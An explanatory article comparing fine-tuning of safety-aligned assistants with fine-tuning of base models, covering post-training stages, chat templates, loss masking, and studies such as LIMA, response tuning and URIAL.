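# Fine-tuning a safety-aligned assistant and fine-tuning a base model: what the first can lose and what the second must be taught

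## The two starting points and what fine-tuning does to them

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on far less data than its original training used and for a narrower purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Developers who publish their models often publish two versions at each size, and either can be fine-tuned. The base model has learned only to predict the next token of text, which is a word or a piece of one. The assistant is the same model after more training that taught it to answer users and refuse harmful requests. Papers also call it a chat, instruct or aligned model. Each version is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

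The choice between a safety-aligned assistant and a base model matters because new training might damage the assistant's existing behaviors, while a base model has to learn those behaviors from the new training.

### From base model to assistant

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the request "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" to show the difference between a base model and an assistant. The base model may well continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", because it has learned which text tends to follow which, and the request could easily be part of a list of similar lines. The assistant starts describing how to make tiramisu. In the words of *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), base models treat instructions as "text to complete rather than commands to execute".

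OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a next-word predictor, and the model's tendency to continue a request instead of answering it was an early commercial nuisance. Fortune (2022) reported that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce more phrases of the same kind. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that customers could get useful work from the model with carefully built prompts. OpenAI developed InstructGPT to address the problem. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on examples people had written of the behaviour it wanted, then collected human rankings of the model's outputs for a further round of training.

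Developers still follow that outline. Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant, and it usually has several stages. First, the model trains on demonstrations, each pairing a user's message with the reply the developer wants. Preference training then uses pairs of replies, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), training on demonstrations continues the same kind of next-token objective as pretraining on different text, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a reward over the model's own outputs.

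The Allen Institute for AI has published one such route in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training (a late stage of next-token training on selected text) on 100 billion more, then a stage for long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these stages took about 47 days on the institute's cluster. Post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. The gap is much larger when measured in tokens. *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that an earlier assistant in the family, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, was trained on 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in mid-training and 1.6 billion in post-training. Post-training, the stage that made the model an assistant, therefore accounted for roughly one token in 2,900.

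Safety alignment, the trained tendency to refuse or safely redirect harmful requests while helping with the rest, takes up only a fraction of that part. For the Olmo 3 model that answers without long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 prompts in the demonstration stage, and about 110,000 of them, or one in twenty, came from safety datasets. In preference training the share was about one in ten. Most of the safety behavior seems to have come from the demonstrations, since the 32-billion-parameter version scored 92.1 on the team's safety tests after that stage and 89.5 after the other two.

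The distinction between base models and safety-aligned assistants has become less clear than the definitions suggest. In the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, mid-training already includes instruction following and transcripts of AI agents at work, formatted with the chat template (the fixed markers that label each speaker's turn). Olmo 3's mid-training also contains instruction data, but without the markers. The effects vary among base models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the Qwen2.5 base models readily answer questions without a template, perhaps because their pretraining included question-and-answer text. Yet in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when the prompts were in chat format. A model can evidently learn to answer questions from plain text and still fail to interpret the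 markers.

Any result about base models depends partly on what data the developer trained them on before post-training, and outsiders often cannot check this. Because of this concern, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, a weaker model whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining.

### What the training rewards

Most people who fine-tune a model use demonstrations, and the mathematics is short. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it for a dataset of $m$ demonstrations. Each has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), a user's message $u_i$ and a target reply $a_i$:

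$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights at the start of the run, and $\Delta\theta$ is the weight update, the total change in the weights over the run. The term $p$ is the probability that the model, given the conversation so far, produces exactly the reply in the data. Its negative logarithm is near zero when $p$ is near one and grows as $p$ falls.

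The training objective is to make the replies in the dataset more probable after the messages that precede them. A model writes one token at a time, so the negative log-probability of a whole reply is a sum over its tokens. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this total, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training can therefore reduce the total most where the demonstrated reply differs from what the model would have written.

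The fine-tuning loss is summed over the demonstrations and measures only how likely the model is to produce the target replies. It doesn't measure how the model responds to a request for help with fraud, or whether it can still translate French. An update that made the target replies slightly more likely would lower the loss even if the model then stopped refusing harmful requests altogether.

Behaviour that fine-tuning does not exercise need not disappear. Training starts at $\theta$ and moves in small steps, and whatever those steps leave undisturbed stays as it was, though nothing in the objective preserves it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) contains a small, unplanned example. The researchers first tried to teach assistants new facts by training them on plain sentences, without the chat template. The models became much worse at following instructions, although no sentence in the data had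 anything to do with instructions. The researchers then wrapped every sentence as a user's message to keep the models used to the format.

Fine-tuning uses the same objective for both starting points, and only the initial weights $\theta$ differ. An assistant's weights already encode refusals, while a base model's weights may give a direct answer very little probability.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

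There are two common ways to update the model's weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ can be any matrix of the same shape. This is flexible but takes a lot of memory and compute.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, give the formula as

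$$W^{+} = W + AB$$

where $W$ has $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, $A$ is a tall, thin matrix of size $d_1 \times r$, and $B$ is a short, wide one of size $r \times d_2$. The number $r$, the rank, is much smaller than either dimension. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in its place, one for every 256. At rank 128, which Wu and colleagues used in their main experiments, it trains about a million, or one for every 16.

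LoRA can change a model's behaviour even though it freezes the original weights. Deleting $AB$ restores the old model, but users talk to a model that runs on the sum of $W$ and $AB$, and $AB$ can alter any behaviour that depends on $W$, including refusals. LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which each matrix can move, but not how far it moves along them. It also uses the same objective as full fine-tuning, which has no term for behaviour outside the training data.

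### How far apart the two checkpoints are

Since post-training is so short, one might expect it to leave the weights nearly where they were, and it does. Wu and colleagues measure the distance with a relative gap ratio:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_B - W_I|}{\sum |W_B| + \sum |W_I|}$$

$W_B$ is a weight matrix from the base model, $W_I$ is the same matrix in the assistant, and each sum runs over all the entries. The ratio is 0 when the matrices are identical and approaches 1 when one is vastly larger than the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the ratio averages 0.016. The two matrices have nearly the same total size, so the denominator is about twice the size of either, and a ratio of 0.016 means an average change of about 3 percent of the average size of a weight. The ratio was below 0.05 for every pair that Wu and colleagues measured, and it was lower for larger models than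 for smaller ones.

The two checkpoints can behave very differently. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on only 1,030 demonstrations, then compared the untouched base model with the result on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model picks the better of two replies. Two equally good models would each win half the time, but the base model won only 2.4 percent. In the same comparison for OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the base model won 4.7 percent.

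Those percentages come from different models than the 0.016, and Hewitt and colleagues did not measure distances between weights, so the figures can't be used to convert weight distance into a change in behavior. The percentages do show that very little training can turn a model that mostly does not answer into one that does. An average over billions of weights also doesn't capture the direction of the change, and the same amount of movement may have no effect on behavior in one direction and a large effect in another.

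If a slight shift in the weights was enough to install refusals, a slight shift during later fine-tuning might be enough to weaken them. A small $\sigma$ between an assistant before and after fine-tuning would then be no evidence that its refusals survived, and someone would have to test whether it still refuses.

### Testing for unsafe answers

The usual test gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the unsafe answers. Qi and colleagues built a list of 330 requests from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their policies, with 30 requests in each of 11 categories, including malware, fraud and economic harm. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the request, the model's answer and a scoring guide, and had it rate the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of requests whose answers scored 5, the most harmful rating. Other papers use the term "attack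 success rate". Here, "unsafe-answer rate" covers all of these measures and means the share of harmful test requests that the model answered unsafely, according to a judge.

Qi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. They also kept the system prompt the same before and after fine-tuning, because the prompt alone can change the rate of bad answers. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 4.5 percent under the standard prompt of one harmless dataset and 5.5 percent under that of another. With 330 requests, each answer accounts for 0.3 percentage points, so Llama-2-7b-Chat's initial rate of 0.3 percent under one of these prompts represents one bad answer.

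The threshold is also a choice. An answer rated 4 counts as safe here, but a stricter team could count it as unsafe and report a higher rate of unsafe answers for the same model. Rates from papers with different requests, judges and thresholds are therefore hard to compare, and the change in rate on one test within one paper is much more informative.

A model can also get a low rate because it answers badly. If it responds to a harmful request with nonsense, or with a list of similar requests, it has not refused, but the judge finds no harmful content to mark. Qi and colleagues suspected something like this in their own results, where more passes over the training data did not always raise the rate, probably because overfitting had made the models worse at answering. The problem is most serious for a base model that has not been fine-tuned, which may look safe on such a test because it does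 not answer questions.

### The firm's choice

A hypothetical firm sells kitchen equipment and has 2,000 question-and-answer pairs from its help desk. All the pairs are harmless, with no dangerous requests and no refusals. Wu and colleagues also used 2,000 examples in their main experiments, so the number is realistic. The firm wants a model that answers customers the way its staff do, and it can download either an open base model or the assistant that the developer built from it. With either model, it will minimise the same objective on the same pairs, using full fine-tuning or LoRA.

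The claim about the assistant is that training on these 2,000 pairs can weaken its refusals, even though none of them contains anything it would refuse. The firm might never notice, because it would test the model on questions about ovens and mixers, and the model could get better at those while giving unsafe answers more often.

The base model is said to have little safety alignment to lose, but the 2,000 training pairs have to teach it conversation as well as kitchen equipment. It must learn from them to follow a question with an answer, to recognize whose turn it is to speak, and to end a reply. None of the pairs contains a refusal, so if the finished model refuses a harmful request, that behavior must come from somewhere else.

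## What conversational structure is and how demonstrations teach it

Conversational structure is the set of conventions that turn a string of text into a dialogue. Each message belongs to a speaker, a request gets an answer, and a reply ends so that the other party can speak. Users rarely notice these conventions because an assistant nearly always follows them. A base model has processed plenty of dialogue from interviews, novels and forum threads during pretraining, but that training never taught it to take one fixed role.

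### How a base model breaks the conventions

The best-known failure is to continue a request instead of answering it, as with the tiramisu recipe. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses how the text would continue if it came from "a random webpage".

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four habits of base models: repeating the question, inventing further questions, adding background without answering, and answering incoherently or unhelpfully. The last is a problem of skill more than structure, because the model has at least treated the question as something to answer.

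A base model may also fail to keep to one speaker. When researchers asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a different question about socks, answered it, then wrote and answered another. The output was a well-formed dialogue in form, if not in content, but GPT-3 wrote both speakers' parts.

Training determines which role a model plays in a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Llama3-8b-Base to write the user's messages, using about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They tested it on users' messages from a separate collection, giving each model a short summary of what the user wanted. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Their model scored 7.4, the original base model 40.9 and Meta's assistant version 36.3. Training the base model for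 this role also worked better than training the assistant version. They conclude that a base model is neutral and can learn either role.

Base models have difficulty ending a reply. In pretraining, the end-of-text token marks the end of a whole document, and a document seldom stops after one answer. Base models can also have difficulty carrying context across messages. Next-token prediction gives a model a lot of practice at using earlier text, but it does not teach that a request made three messages ago still applies, so a base model may stay on topic but stop following the instruction.

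Several of these failures appear together in an exercise from the "Instruction Fine-Tuning" chapter of the *RLHF Book*, an online textbook. Students fine-tune a small base model, OLMo-2 1B, and print its answers to the same prompts every 50 training steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes garbled role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers and stops.

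### One demonstration, token by token

Suppose a customer of the kitchen firm asked whether a steel pan can go in the dishwasher, and a member of staff replied, "Yes, but dry it straight away." Before training, software uses the chat template to turn the question and reply into a single string. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat is still just a sequence of tokens for the model to continue.

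In one common template the string opens with a start-of-message marker, the word "user" and a line break. The customer's question follows, then an end-of-message marker. Another start marker comes next, with the word "assistant" and a line break, then the reply and a final end marker. Each start or end marker is usually a single special token. *Magpie* (2024) writes the part that an assistant receives before it answers as

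$$x = T_{\text{pre-query}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post-query}}$$

where $\oplus$ joins strings and $q$ is the question. $T_{\text{pre-query}}$ opens the user's message, and $T_{\text{post-query}}$ closes it and opens the assistant's. The wording of the labels seems to matter little. Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B, and their conclusions did not change.

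The training loss in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* is the usual sum of negative log-probabilities over tokens. Most people who train assistants leave some tokens out, which a mask $m_t$ makes explicit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise. The customer's question and the role labels get 0, so the model uses them as context but is not trained to predict them. The reply and its end marker get 1.

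The first token that counts is therefore "Yes". Training raises its probability after the question and the opening of the assistant's message. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, alternatives such as the start of another question become less likely. The same happens at each later token of the reply. The last token that counts is the end marker after the full stop, so training makes the model more likely to stop there.

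The mask also determines whose messages the model learns to write. If the customer's words counted in training, the model would learn to write the customer's messages too, which is what Naous and colleagues wanted but the firm does not. Anyone training on whole conversations with Hugging Face's software has to switch on a setting to count only the assistant's messages.

The RLHF Book describes two common ways to train on a conversation with several assistant replies. One trains the model on every assistant reply. The other trains it only on the last reply and treats the rest of the conversation as context. With the second method, developers can still train on the earlier replies by making several examples from the conversation, each ending at a different reply.

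### Why a model runs on

The program that generates text takes one token from the model, adds it to the string and repeats this until the model produces a designated stop token or the text reaches a length limit. The program doesn't check whether the answer is complete.

If the training loss never included the end marker, the model may give it almost no probability after "straight away." The model must then produce something else, and the most likely text after a finished answer in a dialogue is the other person's next line. So it writes a new question from the customer and answers that too, perhaps repeating this until it reaches the length limit.

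A user described the milder form of this problem in the forum thread *How to convert from base to instruct*. After fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the user got proper answers, but the model did not finish them with its end-of-turn marker. Editing the configuration files did not help, because they can set which token the program stops at but can't make the model produce it. Another participant advised putting the marker at the end of every training example and including it in the loss. Nobody reported whether this worked, though the advice fits how the loss function works.

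The marker can also drop out of training by accident. Software brings short examples to a common length by adding padding tokens, which it ignores in the loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* advises against using the same token for padding and for the end of a text, because the model may then not learn to predict endings properly. Software that ignores every copy of that token would ignore the real endings too. A contributor to another thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, recommends checking which tokens receive loss, since a run can train on the wrong ones and still finish without an error.

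### When training and use follow different templates

Two assistants made from the same base model can use different markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts each user message between a pair of instruction tags, while Zephyr-7B, which also started from Mistral-7B, labels each speaker's role. Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers would make these models perform drastically worse, though it gives no measurements. Training raised the probability of an answer after one specific string and never covered the wrong markers, so how well the model responds to them depends on what else it has learned.

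If the program leaves off the opening of the assistant's message, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying, partly because the mask meant it never had to produce the role labels itself. Adding a special token twice can also hurt performance. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, minor template errors or a mismatch with the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) can break training.

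The end marker needs the same care. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) compares model families and finds that GLM-Z1 ends a reply with a general end-of-text token, whereas Kimi-K2.7-Code uses an end-of-message marker even though its vocabulary contains another ending token. Some Qwen base models come with a chat template, but their default stop token differs from the template's end marker, so Hugging Face tells users to change the stop token to match. Otherwise, a model could end its reply correctly and the program would keep generating text.

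If the kitchen firm starts from the assistant, it should use the developer's template. If it starts from the base model, it has more freedom to choose a template, but it must use the same one in training and with customers.

### LIMA and its thousand demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMa on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Many developers at the time assumed that a good assistant needed a very large set of demonstrations or a lot of human feedback. *LIMA* also gave the model a new end-of-turn token, because the existing end-of-text token might carry another meaning from pretraining.

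"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used 1,000 demonstrations: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction, 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and 200 that the researchers wrote. From Stack Exchange they kept highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and discarded those written in the first person, which do not sound like an assistant. The questions were varied and the answers had a consistent style.

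In the main test, crowd workers saw 300 prompts, each with one answer from LIMA and one from another assistant, and said which was better or that neither was. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained on human feedback. These percentages include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4 outright 57 percent of the time. Workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations. The researchers wrote most of the test prompts and acknowledge that the prompt writers had significant contact with the people who wrote training examples, so the test was probably closer to the training data than a stranger's questions would have been.

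Each of the 1,000 demonstrations had one question and one answer. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with the model to test whether it could handle several exchanges. It referred back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. In one, they asked it to turn an answer about time travel into a fictional essay, and it mostly repeated the answer.

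The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained again from the base model. With the same opening prompts, failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. The new model was better in seven conversations and tied in three. The rates are imprecise because there were only ten conversations and the researchers graded them themselves, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 15 failures to one. The 30 dialogues made up only 3 percent of the new training set, which suggests that the base model already had most of what it needed to follow a conversation.

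### Why current recipes use millions

Open recipes now use thousands of times as many demonstrations. Besides Olmo 3, they include *Instella* (2025) and the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model small enough for phones and similar devices. Another is *Rufus-Air* (2026), in which Chang, Cheng and colleagues trained a large base model at Amazon.

| Recipe | Model size (parameters) | Demonstrations |
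|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 65 billion | 1,000 |
| *Instella* | 3 billion | 2.3 million |
| Ettinger and colleagues | up to 32 billion | 2.15 million |
| Chang and colleagues | 106 billion | 9.01 million |
| *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* | 0.3 billion | 3.16 million |

The Olmo 3 figure understates the total because Ettinger and colleagues started this stage from a model already trained on demonstrations of long reasoning. They found that this earlier training improved the result significantly.

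Most of the extra data teaches skills other than conversation. In Chang and colleagues' set, general chat makes up 18 percent of the demonstrations and 12 percent of the tokens that count toward the loss. Mathematics accounts for 29 percent of those tokens, and transcripts of AI agents writing software for another 20 percent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses Olmo 3's data, lists 227,579 demonstrations of tool use and 186,345 of Python programming alongside 302,406 ordinary chats. Examples have also become longer, from an average of 750 tokens in LIMA to nearly 5,000 in Chang and colleagues' set.

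Reinforcement learning, which comes later in post-training, can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one in a format that an automatic checker can read. Chang and colleagues therefore treat training on demonstrations as a stage that builds capabilities rather than a warm-up. Before any reinforcement learning, their model scored 57.8 percent on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, while the official assistant that another developer had built from the same base model scored 33.6 percent. Their model scored lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 68.2 percent against 73.9 percent.

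None of this shows that nine million is the right number. Chang and colleagues went through their data three times, but their test scores levelled off during the first pass. They did not report training on a smaller set. The RLHF Book suggests about a million prompts and says that returns diminish quickly after that. In LIMA's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT. That test did not cover agents or hard mathematics, so it doesn't conflict with the recipes that use more data. An assistant seems to need little data to learn conversation but a lot to learn the other things people now expect of it.

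### Structure, skill, tone and safety

A model can take its turns correctly and still be poor at following instructions. Chang and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations containing 66.7 million turns, including system messages and tool outputs. After that training and two rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, the model scored only 31.1 percent on Multi-challenge, a test of following instructions across a long conversation. The team then ran reinforcement learning on 14,000 single requests and 13,000 conversations in which another model played a difficult user, changing earlier requirements and adding distractions. One check was whether the reply avoided shellfish dishes after the user had mentioned an allergy in the first message. A reply recommending prawns would fail this check even if it came at the right moment and in the right role. After this training, the model's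 Multi-challenge score rose to 55.8 percent.

LIMA had a similar but smaller gap. It could hold a conversation but was unreliable when a request specified the layout of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. Zhou and colleagues added six demonstrations with layout requirements, and the model then produced a marketing plan with the headings they asked for, although the training data contained no marketing plans. They tried only a few such requests.

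Tone is also separate from conversational structure. When Lin and colleagues compared assistants with their base models token by token, the words whose probability had changed most often included "Thank", "However" and "sorry". A reply without thanks is less polite, but it is still a reply. "Sorry" is harder to classify because an assistant uses it both to be courteous and to begin a refusal.

A refusal has the same structure as any other answer, since it follows the user's request, comes from the assistant, and ends. The kitchen firm's pairs could therefore teach a base model every convention of dialogue without including a refusal. Zhou and colleagues included 13 demonstrations in which the assistant partly or fully rejects a harmful request and explains why.

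## How much of a conversation a base model must be shown

LIMA's thousand demonstrations turned a base model into a passable assistant, and 30 dialogues fixed most of its trouble with follow-up requests. So few examples may not have taught the model much, because it may already have been able to answer questions and needed only a little training to start doing so. Researchers have tested this by removing parts of the demonstrations and checking whether the trained model still answers.

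### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues named the idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means all of post-training, not just safety. A base model could follow a question with another question, a forum signature, an advertisement or an answer. On this view, post-training only teaches it to choose the answer and write it in an assistant's style. They inferred that, if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

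LIMA's success fits the corollary but only weakly tests the hypothesis, because its thousand training pairs still showed the model complete exchanges, including which answer belongs to which question. If the model had already learned that link in pretraining, fine-tuning should work even when the examples don't show it.

### Replies without questions

Hewitt and colleagues ran that test. In what they call response tuning, they deleted the requests from the demonstrations and minimised

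$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid \varnothing)$$

over the $k$ replies $a_i$ in the data, where $\varnothing$ stands for an empty request. They kept the chat template, so each example had an empty user's message followed by a reply. The replies came from the LIMA data with its 30 dialogues, 1,030 examples in all. A model trained this way gets plenty of evidence about what replies look like and none about which request each one answers.

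On AlpacaEval, Llama-2-7B trained on replies alone won 43.3 percent of comparisons against the same base model trained on full pairs of questions and replies. The untrained base model won 2.4 percent. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the figures were 43.7 and 4.7 percent. Including the questions in training helped, but most of the improvement came without them.

The model could still have seen some of the missing questions, because some replies open by restating them. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 such replies, then retrained OLMo. Its win rate was 43.3 percent, almost the same as before. Replacing the speaker labels with the letters A and B also made little difference, and Llama-2-7B still had a win rate of 41.8 percent.

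An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently found much the same in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They trained four newer base models on only the replies from three datasets and asked people to rate the answers. On average across the datasets, raters accepted 84 percent of answers from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and 90 percent from the 9-billion-parameter version. These two models won about 38 and 40 percent of comparisons against models trained on full pairs, a slightly larger gap than Hewitt and colleagues measured.

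### What the base model had already learned

If a base model has already learned which answers go with which requests, it is odd that it so rarely gives them. Hewitt and colleagues looked for an explanation in the probabilities. They took two unrelated request-and-reply pairs and checked whether

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

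where response′ is the reply to the other request. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, for instance, the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the recipe than to some advice about job interviews. Both probabilities can be tiny, so a model can pass without ever writing either reply. A model that ignored the request would pass half the time.

The base version of Llama-2-7B passed 80.4 percent of the time, and the version trained on LIMA's full pairs passed 77.4 percent of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 percent. Ordinary training on demonstrations didn't improve the ranking in either model.

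This suggests that the base model already gives the right answer a higher probability than wrong ones, but gives other kinds of text, such as a further request, a higher probability than any answer. Training on replies makes all answer-like text more probable, and the right answer stays ahead of the wrong ones. But the test is easy, because a random reply is usually about a different subject and a model could pass by matching topics. Passing doesn't show that the model could write a correct answer itself.

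### Training on the wrong kind of reply

Response tuning still shows the model what good replies look like. Hewitt and colleagues went further by training base models on a single narrow task, so the replies in the training data were wrong for almost any other request. One might expect a model trained only on poems to write poems whatever the user asked, or to produce nonsense.

The table gives win rates against the same base model trained on LIMA's full pairs.

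| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games from player ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes from the name of a dish | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python code from short requests | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| School arithmetic problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Varied replies without requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

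Models trained on four of the five tasks often answered ordinary questions in ordinary prose. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on arithmetic explained that some names come from Native American tribes and others from explorers. Most of its answers still ended with four hash signs and a whole number, as solutions in the arithmetic data do. It followed the full arithmetic style only when a request resembled an arithmetic problem.

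The chess model was the exception, as it answered the question about state names with a list of moves, and nearly all its other outputs were chess games too. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games open with one of very few moves, so training made those opening tokens overwhelmingly likely after any input. The chess inputs were also just pairs of player ratings, with nothing like a request in words.

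These successes are partial, since even the best narrow model lost about seven in ten comparisons. But they show that a base model can give some good general answers without first training on any.

### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then dropped training altogether and wrote a small program that adjusts the base model's probabilities as it generates text. For a candidate token $w$ after the text $x$,

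$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The rules give every token a score, and a score of $s$ multiplies the token's weight by $e^s$ relative to a token with a score of zero.

The first rule raises the score of the end-of-text token in proportion to the reply's length. After 100 tokens it adds 6, which makes ending about 400 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as it would be under the base model alone. Another rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers the scores of "I", "We" and "should", which base models tended to use at the start of mistaken refusals, and slightly raises those of line breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for lists and headings. The last rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token the reply has already used, which cuts that token's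 likelihood relative to unused tokens to about a fifth of what it was.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons with the model trained on LIMA, about as many as it won after the best single-task training. It won 10.4 percent without the rule about endings, 14.3 percent without the repetition penalty, and 16.3 percent without the 15 token changes.

The rules don't depend on the user's question, so everything specific in an answer has to come from the base model. This is good evidence that the step from continuing text to answering is simple. But the resulting assistant is poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three sample answers and consider only one, on how to play kickball, really good.

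### A prompt in place of training

Lin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They checked how the matching base model ranked each token in replies written by assistants. The base model ranked the assistant's token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The two models differed most at the start of a reply. Once a reply had begun with words such as "Thank you for asking!", the base model could continue it fluently.

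Lin and colleagues wrote the opening of a conversation for base models to continue, without changing the models' weights. Their prompt, called URIAL, has a general description of a helpful assistant followed by three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. Most of the example answers acknowledge the question, work through a list of points and finish with a short summary. Language models graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy. Llama-2-70B with the prompt averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for Meta's own assistant version, and Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its assistant version. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, below its assistant version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues did not claim that a prompt could replace training for coding, mathematics or agents.

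The same prompt did less well in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried it on more models with MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-part conversations scored from 1 to 10. On the first request, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 with the prompt, while the finished assistant scored 8.96. Llama-3-8B scored 6.84 with the prompt, and its assistant version scored 8.29. Only two of the base models matched their official assistants on first requests, and Lin and colleagues had used both in the original study.

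The prompt had also been getting credit for the effect of the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues generated text by always taking the most probable token, and their code penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first requests, against 7.00 with the full prompt. Penalising repetition is also one of the three rules that Hewitt and colleagues wrote by hand, so a good part of what looks like missing conversational ability may come from how the program picks tokens.

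Zhao and colleagues repeated the replies-only experiment with examples in the prompt. Deleting the three example questions and keeping the answers barely changed Mistral's score, which went from 6.99 to 6.94. Deleting the answers instead lowered it to 5.90, and pairing each question with another question's answer lowered it to 5.04. A base model evidently doesn't need examples that link questions to answers, but it will copy a wrong link if the prompt contains one.

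### Conversations in the pretraining data

This would be less surprising if the base models had already trained on conversations with assistants, and some probably have. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot rule out that recent base models such as Llama or Mistral trained on other models' outputs, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of them.

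The Qwen2.5 base models are the clearest example of base models that can answer questions without a template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that they answered all 500 mathematics questions in a test without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, which led the researchers to call it a nearly pure base model. Templates helped the Llama and DeepSeek models answer, but the Qwen-Math template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics tests from 38.2 percent to 26.5 percent, perhaps because the model had been trained on each question and answer as one continuous text.

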